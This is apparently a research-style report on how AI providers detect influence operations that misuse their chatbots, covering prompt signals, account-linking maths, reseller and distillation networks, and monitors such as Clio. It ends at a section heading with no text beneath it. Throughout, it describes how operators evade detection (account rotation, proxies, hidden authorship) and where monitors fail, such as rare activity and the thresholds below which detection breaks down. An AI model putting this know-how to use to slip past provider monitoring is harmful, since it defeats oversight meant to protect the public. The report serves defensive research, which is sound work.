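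The users' other requests made the case much stronger. One called the accounts he ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform, and told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China. Others used the vocabulary of China's public security system, asking for assessments of the "public opinion risk" from protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai and people petitioning the authorities. They also asked ChatGPT to design software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but didn't suggest how to collect it.

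A request for posts in bulk is weak evidence without such context, as Anthropic's Kenyan case shows. One person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts and told it to make them look like spontaneous public comment. Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person used the same template to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. An automated screen for the format alone would not have distinguished the retail promotions from the political posts.

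Operators who write both a post and the replies to it leave a more specific pattern. KPBS (2025) describes an operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", which used ChatGPT to write critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party, and then to write a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. Readers of the article could not tell that the same operation had written the critical comments, but OpenAI had records of both.

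Sometimes a provider can confirm its suspicion by searching for the outputs online. In operation "Fish Food", OpenAI found one prompt that had produced seven posts for X, then found six of the posts on six different X accounts. None of the accounts that posted the operation's English comments declared a connection to Rybar, the Russian media network behind the ChatGPT accounts.

### A Chinese prompt for an American voice

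The users in "Data Center Bandwagon" wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and asked it to write comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI thought they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

The team asked ChatGPT for comic strips and comments for American readers about a capacity auction, in which a power grid operator pays generators to guarantee future supply. It started from a regional newspaper's genuine reporting on rising auction prices and told ChatGPT to blame data centres and AI, and to say that ordinary households would end up paying. It also had ChatGPT add text to generic pictures of the electricity market.

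The team's other audience was Chinese people living abroad. To reach them, it posed as immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. It drafted messages to a YouTuber urging that a former Chinese police officer, now living in America, speak about the failures of American policy. OpenAI considered it a new tactic to use invented immigrants to encourage a real critic. The team also asked ChatGPT to insult Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him.

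Operators choose a persona's language to suit the audience, but they usually write instructions in the language they work in. Many honest people also prompt in Chinese and publish in English, so the mismatch is suspicious only if it contradicts something the persona claims. A lifelong Ohio resident complaining about her electricity bill would have no obvious reason to draft the complaint in Chinese. A Chinese mother who had moved to Ohio might well, so the mismatch helped detect only half of this campaign. The immigrant personas were suspicious because one small team was writing as all of them.

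Smaller mismatches are weaker evidence. One group of users claimed to work for a consultancy in Hong Kong, where people normally write in Traditional characters, but prompted in Simplified ones. OpenAI inferred that they were on the mainland. Many mainlanders work in Hong Kong, however, so the script is weak evidence of where the users were. The group was also apparently trying to recruit American officials as sources rather than sway the public.

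An operator who prompts in the audience's language avoids a language mismatch, but text pasted from a colleague can still introduce one. The user behind "No Bell", an operation aimed at Africa, mostly wrote to ChatGPT in English but pasted in some Russian material, including detailed feedback on articles that the user attributed to a manager. That feedback suggested that a second person had authority over the work, which a language mismatch alone would not have shown.

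### Instructions to hide the author

The "No Bell" user asked for prose in the style of a human journalist and for text without the dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI. OpenAI found one of the articles on a Ghanaian news site with the dashes removed, which had left the text garbled. Such requests are almost worthless as evidence by themselves, because they may also come from anyone who would be embarrassed to be caught using a chatbot, or from an editor who dislikes dashes.

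Requests to hide who is speaking, or on whose behalf, are stronger evidence of an operation. The Russian users who promoted the Burke Institute wanted ChatGPT to remove traces of their nationality, and the developers of the Malaysian platform had Claude remove the names of Russian and Chinese state outlets from republished articles. Some people have honest reasons for anonymity, as an exile with family at home may. But removing a state broadcaster's name from its own article protects nobody from reprisals and mainly misleads readers about the source.

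A prompt can reveal what an operator wants to keep out of the output, because the operator usually has to name it. The "Tech and Tariffs" users specified that their cartoons should show President Trump and contain no imagery of China or its leader, Xi Jinping. Someone who saw only the finished cartoon would have seen an attack on Trump, but not the instruction to leave out China.

Operators can also follow such rules and still leave a trace in the output. Anthropic linked one network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The network's early posts deliberately avoided naming the group to look neutral, but most of its output replaced "Woman, Life, Freedom", the slogan of Iran's 2022 protests, with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". A slogan is weak evidence of who runs an account, because sincere supporters repeat it too, but a neutral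 news page would be unlikely to use it.

Several weak signals together are stronger evidence than one, but multiplying their likelihood ratios often overstates how much stronger. If two signals had ratios of 5 and 10 and were independent, an account that showed both would have a combined ratio of 50, but signals are rarely independent. A marketing agency in Shenzhen with American customers would prompt in Chinese, request short English posts in batches and ask for a natural tone, all for the same innocent reason, which multiplying the three ratios would count three times.

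### One story for opposing sides

LKM, the French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites, had Claude rewrite the same source story with opposite political slants. Each site's readers saw only one version, which might have passed for ordinary partisan journalism. Anthropic could see that the same customer had requested both versions, always in the same output format. KPBS reports a similar contradiction in "Sneer Review", whose posts both praised and criticised the Trump administration's dismantling of the US Agency for International Development.

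Requesting arguments for both sides is evidence against sincere belief, since someone who wants to win an argument does not normally help the other side. It fits a firm with several clients, or an operator who mainly wants people to quarrel. A teacher preparing a classroom debate would make the same request, but would be unlikely to publish the results under invented reporters' names.

Even a professional operator may want posts from opposing sides for a purpose other than publishing them. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it tied to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for people on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic thought the vendor was building up more than 255 fake accounts for later use, but it also described the account names as part of an artificial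 training set and did not conclude that anyone had used them in an operation. The vendor was developing software to sort real people by political loyalty, and could have used invented posts from both camps as practice material for it. That would be surveillance, which Anthropic forbids, rather than an influence operation.

### A mission file sent again and again

A language model retains nothing between sessions unless the user's software supplies it again. An operator who wants consistent work therefore has to restate the task each session, and many do so by attaching the same file of instructions. The provider then repeatedly receives the operator's own statement of purpose.

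Anthropic's clearest example is a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement. One person ran it through "Deadshot", an AI persona on a private platform that used Claude as its model. The user supplied the same master file in hundreds of sessions. The file described a coordinated effort, in the region and across the Atlantic, to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", and listed United Arab Emirates officials as recipients of the work.

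The user pursued this mission in five ways at once. They managed about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts, set up a front organisation that published human-rights reports under a copied identity, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. They also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, and prepared dossiers against UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics that linked the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to regional instability.

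The operation worked hard at concealment. The user required that neither speech mention the Emirates, so that the testimony would seem to come from independent local witnesses. An internal report called the influencer network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". The instruction and the report are close to admissions that the operator knew the independence was false and valued it for that reason.

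Anthropic's account is less clear about what came of the work. In its overview of trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the Human Rights Council, but in its description of this case it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience. It also calls the copied organisation Swiss in one passage and Sudanese in another, so the user may have borrowed two identities. The file is good evidence of what the user set out to do, but much weaker evidence that the testimony was delivered in Geneva.

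Standing files are also common in ordinary business, where a company may give its chatbot forbidden words, approved sources and a house style. The network linked to the Iranian opposition group kept similar lists in memory files on a shared AI agent platform, but its files also contained rules for managing accounts and avoiding detection. One user loaded the group's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for colleagues to reuse. A detector therefore has to assess a file's contents, because its presence alone doesn't prove that an influence operation exists.

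These files also change where the evidence is. The opposition network's agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, so users had fewer chances to reveal something in conversation. But the operators had to write down most of what the agent needed to know in the files.

### Reports, pitches and payrolls

The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" had ChatGPT edit work reports about their methods, which a real household worried about its electricity bill would have no use for. One report, on Facebook, discussed how to build believable personas from everyday life, have accounts support one another while appearing unconnected, combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and keep the accounts going if Facebook acted against them.

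Sales pitches can be equally revealing. The main user in "Fish Food" asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, which included running X and Telegram accounts, an "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The same user had ChatGPT edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches, so they show what Rybar wanted to sell, but it may not have found a buyer.

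Staff paperwork can reveal the chain of command. KPBS reports that the people behind "Sneer Review" had ChatGPT write a performance review detailing how they had set up and run the operation. In "Trolling Stone", a campaign about an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a user in Pakistan asked for help carrying out someone else's instructions. The instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, explains that the "Dark Clark" reports discussed wage scales, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center. OpenAI concluded from this that the Russian group probably controlled the center rather than merely watching or working for it.

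Some users name their employer. The users of three Iranian accounts, who had got around Anthropic's block on their country, repeatedly mentioned their locations, institutions and jobs to Claude.

One user worked in or for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a body under Iran's culture ministry. The user produced officially branded documents, including a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The user wrote that the organisation's cultural attachés should direct stories without appearing to tell them.

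Another account belonged to a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad, run by the local Islamic Propaganda Office. The command room's leaders ran a content factory called "Manjanegh" (Catapult), where dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public statements under personas with no visible link to them. Paid campaigns then spread the results through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

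Anthropic linked the remaining account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. The user wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the network attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

Public sources corroborated the roles of individuals involved, which gave Anthropic stronger evidence than users' claims about where they worked or an institution's name at the foot of a page, since both are easy to fake. The paperwork also makes an elaborate impersonation less likely, because much of it was routine work, such as planning a state funeral, that an impersonator would have had little reason to do in private.

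### Why paperwork reveals more than propaganda

An operation's status reports can reveal more than its propaganda. Operators write fake comments for strangers, so they leave out whatever would expose them. They write status reports for people who already know about the operation and want to hear about targets, staff and results. A fake comment may also be identical to one that a sincere person would post, but few people have a legitimate reason to report how many fake accounts they run.

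Prompts can also contain details that investigators can look up. In mid-October 2025, the Chinese law-enforcement user asked for help with a six-part plan for a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user submitted a status report that followed five of the six parts and named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for this unusual phrase and found a few uses of it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. Another of the user's prompts described a website as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", the exact words in the logo of a site that OpenAI had connected to Spamouflage in 2024.

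This user's updates covered much more than one campaign. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), Nimmo says the activity revealed a lot about China's strategy for covert influence and repression abroad. The updates referred to more than 100 tactics, including forged documents and false complaints against dissidents' accounts. They also contained unusually frank reports of failure, which are easier to believe than boasts. One recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

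An innocent user can also submit a document this revealing. A journalist who asked a model to translate leaked Politology files would submit almost the same words as the person who wrote them. Their other requests usually distinguish them. A journalist would ask what the document means, whereas the user in the Takaichi case asked for a plan and, two weeks later, asked the model to polish a report on how it had been carried out.

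### Careful operators are harder to see

Most of the strongest signals depend on operators telling the model more than they should, sometimes through carelessness. The Iranian users, for example, hid their location from Anthropic's registration system but then mentioned it in the chat, perhaps because they didn't feel they needed to hide that they were editing a plan.

Operators do, however, benefit from disclosing their purpose to the model. A prompt that specifies the audience, the client and the forbidden subjects will produce a more useful draft than one that gives only a topic. An operator who withholds the purpose has to do more of the planning and editing by hand, which removes part of the reason for using AI. This incentive to disclose gives a provider some chance of catching disciplined operators as well.

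In two of Anthropic's nine cases, the operators had done much of their planning before they used Claude. The user at Radio Lengo Songo in Bangui arrived with templates and standing instructions, which led Anthropic to conclude that most of the planning had happened offline. The Kenyan user brought finished talking points and mainly needed a large volume of text. Both investigations began with an outside tip, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern. The Radio Lengo Songo user had asked Claude for employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, but Anthropic's review still started with the tip, so even a highly specific request is of little use until someone notices it.

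The published cases probably overstate how much operators usually reveal, because operators who explained themselves to the model were easier to find and attribute. A team that kept its purpose, client and reports out of the prompts would leave mostly translations, summaries and short comments. A provider would have to rely on metadata and links between accounts to catch it.

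## How are separate accounts tied to one operator?

In April 2026, an app studio in China had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps. The personas produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and talked to at least 25,000 people, while the studio advertised its service as fully human. Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The studio's standing instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, whose users know they are chatting with an invented character.

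This was a scam with no political aim, but a careful political operator poses the same problem for a provider. In the hypothetical port campaign, a request to shorten one comment would look innocent. The provider could detect the firm only by noticing that a dozen accounts were writing for the same forty invented residents.

The dating studio's accounts were easier to recognise than its conversations, and two clues to them did not depend on what the personas wrote. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which pass other people's traffic through their own accounts and servers. Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often catch such accounts. The studio also sent its API traffic through a particular server in the United States.

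Some automated screens judge each conversation separately, and others keep a running record for each user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) evaluates a defence that follows a user across sessions, but it assumes the provider can already tie those sessions to one stable identity, such as an account. An operator who moves to a new account starts with a clean record. The provider therefore has to link the accounts before it can judge their requests together.

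### Building a network of accounts

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes the standard method social media researchers use to link separate accounts. They choose kinds of behaviour that would be suspicious if accounts shared them, connect the accounts that do, discard the weak connections, and look for groups among the accounts that are still connected. A provider can apply the same steps to its own records, although it has different behaviour to compare.

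Much of the information a provider can compare across accounts is metadata. Two accounts may connect from the same network address, pay with the same card, have been created on the same afternoon, or stop making requests during the same lunch hour. They may also use the same prompt template, or produce text that later appears on the same set of fake profiles. Most of these features have innocent explanations. A university can share a network address, a family can share a card, and millions of people keep the same office hours. Combining features gives stronger evidence, because many accounts may use a popular template but few will use it within the same minute every morning.

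A shared feature is stronger evidence if few accounts have it. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023), which studies retweeting, gives more weight to accounts that share unpopular posts. Unrelated accounts may well share the same popular post, but they are unlikely to share the same dozen obscure ones. A common formula, borrowed from search engines, sets the weight of a feature at ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that have the feature. Among 100 million accounts, a network exit that 2 million people use would have a weight of about 3.9, and a template that only 100 people use about 13.8.

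Software then compares the weighted features of each pair of accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) lists several measures for this, including cosine similarity. For accounts with feature weights a and b, it is

Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 0 if the accounts share nothing and 1 if they have the same features in the same proportions.

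Many pairs of accounts have something in common, so analysts keep only the strongest connections. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared users by the accounts they retweeted and by their hashtags, links, vocabulary and images. Of 49,333 users who had some similarity to another user, only 542, or 1.1 percent, were in the 11 groups the study examined. Such strict filtering reduces false accusations but misses some coordinated accounts.

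The simplest way to group accounts is to join any that are linked by a chain of connections. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a rare template with C, all three go into one group even though A and C have nothing in common. This method can expose an operator who has changed every detail at some point, but never all of them at once. It can also merge two unrelated customers because of one mistaken connection, so it is safe only if nearly every connection is correct.

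Different kinds of evidence are hard to merge. One existing method connects two accounts if they are similar on any indicator and treats all connections as equally meaningful. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* adds a test for chance, which shuffles the data many times and counts how often a connection at least as strong appears.

The same analysis can start from texts instead of accounts. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that the two approaches are interchangeable because each post is linked to its author. A provider could group near-identical prompts, then look up which accounts sent them.

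### How certain is a link?

An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence a provider needs to link two accounts. Suppose a service has about 100 million accounts, and the operator of a given account secretly runs one other. The odds that another account picked at random belongs to the same operator are about 1 to 100 million.

Each shared feature multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. If an operator always reuses a feature, the sibling is certain to have it, whereas a stranger has it with probability p, the share of all accounts that have it. The ratio is therefore 1/p. A network exit that one account in 50 uses multiplies the odds by 50, a template that one in 6,000 uses multiplies them by 6,000, and working hours that a quarter of users keep multiply them by 4:

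1/100,000,000 × 50 × 6,000 × 4 = 0.012

A match on all three features raises the odds of a shared operator more than a millionfold, but the two accounts are still probably unrelated. Among 100 million accounts, about 83 unrelated accounts would match by coincidence, compared with one run by the same operator.

An investigator then finds that one network of fake profiles has posted text from both accounts. If this multiplies the odds by 10,000, they rise to 120 to 1, which is a probability of about 99 percent.

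That figure is too high, because the features are not independent. Suppose the template comes from a software vendor that sends all its customers' traffic through the same network exit and whose customers all live in one time zone. Anyone with the template would also share the exit and the working hours, so neither would add any evidence. Without them, the odds fall from 120 to 0.6, a probability of about 38 percent.

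The matching posts may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because a firm that rents out fake profiles can post material for two clients who don't know each other. The posts would then connect each client to the firm, but not the clients to each other.

### Twenty-nine accounts and one format

The Bangladeshi operator who automated fake news supporting the Awami League rotated among 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. The operator's program asked for 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator in every batch. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. If the batches were divided evenly, each account would have requested only three or four, too few to stand out by volume.

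The format is much more distinctive. Many people might ask for 15 headlines, but hardly anyone else would ask for the same three quantities, in Bengali, about the same political parties. Like the rare template in the invented example, the format can link accounts, and it would appear in a new account's first batch. Anthropic expected the operator to return, so it built detection around such behavioural signatures, which are combinations of usage signals distinctive enough to recognise the same operator. It also listed the scripts and the output format among the operation's published indicators.

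This was a favourable case for linking accounts because one person in one district ran everything through the same program. The signature also works only until the operator changes the format.

### Users in five countries

A system that relied on location and language would not have linked the users behind "Trolling Stone", the campaign about an alleged Russian cult leader. OpenAI thought that parts of the activity very likely came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that other parts probably came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan wrote prompts in English, while the others wrote mainly in Russian.

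Published text linked the accounts. It appeared on six Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and were all registered on 14 and 15 October 2025. Facebook displays managers' locations for some Pages, including four of these six. Three had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, and the fourth had managers in Pakistan and Uruguay. These locations strongly supported OpenAI's conclusion, because Facebook had worked them out from its own data.

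The users also worked on one another's material. On 26 October, a Russian-speaking user used ChatGPT to edit an article that defended the alleged cult leader against *Rolling Stone*'s Argentine edition. The article appeared online the next day under a Spanish-sounding name, and the operation's comments then cited it. Another Russian-speaking user asked for an English translation of instructions for running the fake accounts. The translation seemed to be meant for a colleague of the user in Pakistan.

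This evidence shows that the users took part in one campaign, but not that they had the same employer. OpenAI connected the Pakistani activity to an operator for hire. Such a firm may have other customers with no interest in the case, so a provider that linked all the firm's accounts to "Trolling Stone" would probably include unrelated ones.

### A shared playbook without shared accounts

Of the three cases, the network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran is the hardest to tie together using metadata. The users did not share account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, so network addresses and payment cards would have barely changed the estimated odds that one operator ran the accounts.

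Anthropic instead relied on what the users had put into "Viktor", their shared AI agent platform. Every workspace used the same operating playbook. The users repeatedly wrote "per our contract" and referred to the group's leadership. At least four of them worked for official media outlets of the group's political front.

The platform alone would have been weak evidence, because all customers of a commercial agent service use the same platform and may also share its default instructions. The playbook was better evidence because it contained the operation's own rules, which an unrelated customer would have had no reason to adopt. Still, supporters of a movement can follow the same playbook without taking orders from the same person. Anthropic thought central direction was likely but could not verify how much control there was.

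In an investigation into surveillance in Iran, Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units. The units shared no code or staff and worked in different ways, but both built software for the same central case-management system. The accounts belonged to one state programme, but they did not have one operator in the sense that the 29 Bangladeshi accounts did.

Even a correct link between accounts does not show that all of them were misused. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small team in Russia that was developing software for armed drones, but eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

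### Linking accounts by the thousand

The largest published examples of account linking come from distillation, training one AI model on another's answers. Companies often distil their own models, but some have secretly copied a competitor's through accounts opened under false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together they made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

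Anthropic relied heavily on metadata in these investigations. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several kinds of account and several routes to the model. However, metadata in the requests matched the public profiles of senior employees. Anthropic could also compare the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. Other companies that had seen the same activity corroborated some of the findings.

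A provider can link thousands of accounts, as in these cases, but copying a model requires far more text than most influence operations do. Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, which reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Alibaba's software inserted the same prompt into every request. The Bangladeshi operator's entire known output was about 100 batches. A small team writing comments by hand might produce even less text and use no template.

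The total of 24,000 linked accounts also doesn't show how many others Anthropic missed or how many innocent accounts it linked in error. The results are still strong evidence that the method can work on a provider's real records.

Bans can produce further evidence of a link. When Anthropic removed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. If one group of accounts stops and another takes up the same work within hours, the two probably have a common operator. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) proposes testing for this deliberately, by slowing down a suspected group at random times and checking whether the work moves elsewhere. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that reassigned its work. But it also flagged an innocent team with a backup system between 82 and 98 percent of the time, because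 such a team also moves its work to other accounts when some slow down.

### Resellers and their customers

Linking accounts to one operator is harder when the operator buys access from a reseller, which passes many customers' requests to a provider through accounts the reseller controls. Some resellers have the provider's permission. Others, known in China as "transfer stations", sell access in places where the provider does not, and often use false identities or stolen credentials. The dating-app studio obtained its access to Claude this way.

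A reseller can make many customers look like one. While investigating biological research, Anthropic examined an account created with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced its logins to servers that a previously banned group of accounts had also used.

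When a reseller runs the accounts, a provider that links them by network address, payment card and creation date may correctly identify the reseller, but an influence operation may be only one of its customers. One proxy network described by Anthropic ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

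A provider has to separate the customers by the requests themselves, including their language, subject and recurring instructions. This is harder when each customer's requests are spread across many accounts. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy traffic to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove the organisation's whole presence instead of banning accounts one by one. It may also require an identity check, but a check on a reseller's account would identify the reseller rather than the customer.

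Some customers do not know which model they are using. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, then displayed Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Each account averaged only five or six requests a day, and the customers had written them for their own purposes. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted to analyse surveillance footage of one person. Anthropic could see the request, but it came through an account in Moonshot's network, and the customer had no relationship with Anthropic.

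An operator may also divide work between several routes to the same model. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, issued a joint advisory on distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the companies involved had used the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, third-party aggregators and transfer stations. Each intermediary may hold customer details that the model's developer lacks, so linking the accounts can require several companies to compare records.

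### Finding groups when metadata is missing

Researchers have tested the social media methods on real accounts, and some studies compare accounts from known influence operations with a control group. The basic steps should carry over to AI providers, because rare features and clusters mean much the same thing in both settings. The thresholds may not carry over, because a retweet points to a particular public post, whereas two people can send the same prompt after copying it from the same tutorial. The studies closest to a provider's situation use public chat logs or simulated traffic rather than a provider's own records.

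*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies cyberattacks split across many accounts so that each part looks harmless. The monitor gives every conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar conversations from other users. Once a group contains enough mildly suspicious material, a language model reviews its conversations together.

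The researchers mixed the attacks with innocent conversations, using 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one. The monitor caught 65.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly refused a request in 1.47 percent of the innocent conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55 percent at the same error rate. This modest advantage narrowed as the innocent traffic grew. People who spent two months trying to defeat the system tended to reuse variants of their attacks after changing accounts, much as the Bangladeshi operator kept the same batch format.

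Khilar considers the harder case where metadata cannot link the accounts, leaving only their queries. The study used a public collection of chats, treating each disguised network address as an account, and replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 from a simulated distillation campaign, each sending no more queries than a typical user. A monitor that looked for groups with jointly unusual topics caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. In earlier tests, methods that examined one account at a time had caught almost none.

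The main obstacle is that innocent people also coordinate. Students ask about the same homework, and companies run the same script from several accounts. Khilar shows that this limits any monitor that relies on queries alone. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like an influence campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. The monitor cannot tell the two apart, so it must flag both equally often. It can therefore catch the campaign at most α/π of the time, or 5 percent if π is 20 percent and α is 1 percent.

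Politics probably makes this worse. In the weeks before an election, genuine volunteers repeat the same slogans, work from the same talking points and ask for help with similar posts, and a covert operation may imitate them to look innocent. Resellers may be even harder to detect, because they forward the requests of real users. Khilar argues that no monitor based only on queries could detect a reseller whose traffic matched that of ordinary customers, though the study did not simulate one.

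The high proportion of campaign accounts in the experiment also made detection easier. The 50 campaign accounts made up between 14 and 50 percent of each population tested, whereas 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 users would be 0.05 percent. When campaign accounts made up 2.5 percent or less of the population, Khilar found no usable detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

Queries were far more useful once some of the accounts were known. Starting from 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96 to 100 percent of them, although it had the advantage of being given the campaign's size and using thresholds set on the test data. A provider would still need another way to find the first few accounts, such as a shared payment card or an outside tip, but it could then use the same approach to search for others with similar prompts.

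## How does a provider get from an alert to a ban?

A provider may first learn of an influence operation from its own software, an employee's research or an outside tip. An investigator then reads the suspect account's requests, looks for related accounts and searches the web for text the model generated. If the evidence is strong enough, the provider bans the accounts and sets its software to detect the same behaviour. It may also share its findings with others. The steps often overlap, because a post found online can lead the investigator to more accounts.

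### Screening one request at a time

A classifier is an automated screen that scores text or accounts for a given kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that check users' requests for potential harm and check Claude's replies before or after the user receives them.

Classifiers need little computing power, but developers usually train them on harms they already have in mind. Classifiers also tend to miss harm that builds up over many requests, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that cheats advertisers.

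Anthropic developed two methods that look at many conversations together. Clio compares conversations from many users, and hierarchical summarisation usually examines everything one user has done.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe software that sorts a sample of Claude conversations into groups by subject. Analysts do not have to tell it which subjects to look for. The original version worked in four steps:

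1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, read each conversation and answered set questions about it. One question asked what the user wanted overall, and the answer could be at most two sentences long.
2. Another model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
3. An algorithm known as k-means sorted the embeddings into k clusters.
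4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named and described each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 closest ones outside it. It also arranged the clusters into broader categories.

K-means assigns each conversation to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats until little changes. In doing so it tries to minimise

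Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample but keeps the exact values secret, because an operator could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

Anthropic's staff found at least two coordinated networks through Clio. In one cluster, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and concluded that they were automated and working together. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic does not usually remove a user for one breach of its rule on sexual content, but it banned these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also led staff to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

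A search for identical text would have missed the formats that several of these groups used, but Clio could still cluster them because it compares meanings. This should help against operators who reword their prompts, although none of the three groups was political.

Anthropic used Clio to look for political misuse before the 2024 US elections. Claude first picked out conversations even loosely related to American politics, and Clio grouped them for staff to review. Most of the election activity Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited. This showed that Clio could help staff find political work, but finding hidden sponsors is much harder.

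Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, whose topics they knew in advance. Clio assigned 94 percent to the correct topic out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set, covering 18 harmful topics, its accuracy was 84 percent. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations. In a separate check of 200 real conversations, human reviewers judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate.

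These figures measure how well Clio describes and sorts conversations, which is easier than finding an influence operation. A covert campaign about electricity prices has the same topic as honest complaints about them. Clio's published summary instructions also tell the model to leave out proper nouns. If Anthropic uses the same instructions in its safety work, Clio would summarize a request for 50 posts praising Kenya's energy minister as a request for posts praising a politician, which would resemble many other requests.

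Small operations are even harder to find. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour and cannot prove that something is absent. A run that sampled one conversation in 20 would pick up about five of the roughly 100 batches that the Bangladeshi operator requested, which may be too few to form a separate cluster.

Clio is cheap enough to run often, since analysing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices. In safety investigations, Anthropic also runs it on part of its API traffic and relaxes some of its privacy protections so that authorised staff can trace a cluster to particular accounts. Customers with zero data retention can be exempt. At the time of the paper, Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster alone, because innocent users might be in it.

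### Summarising one user's activity

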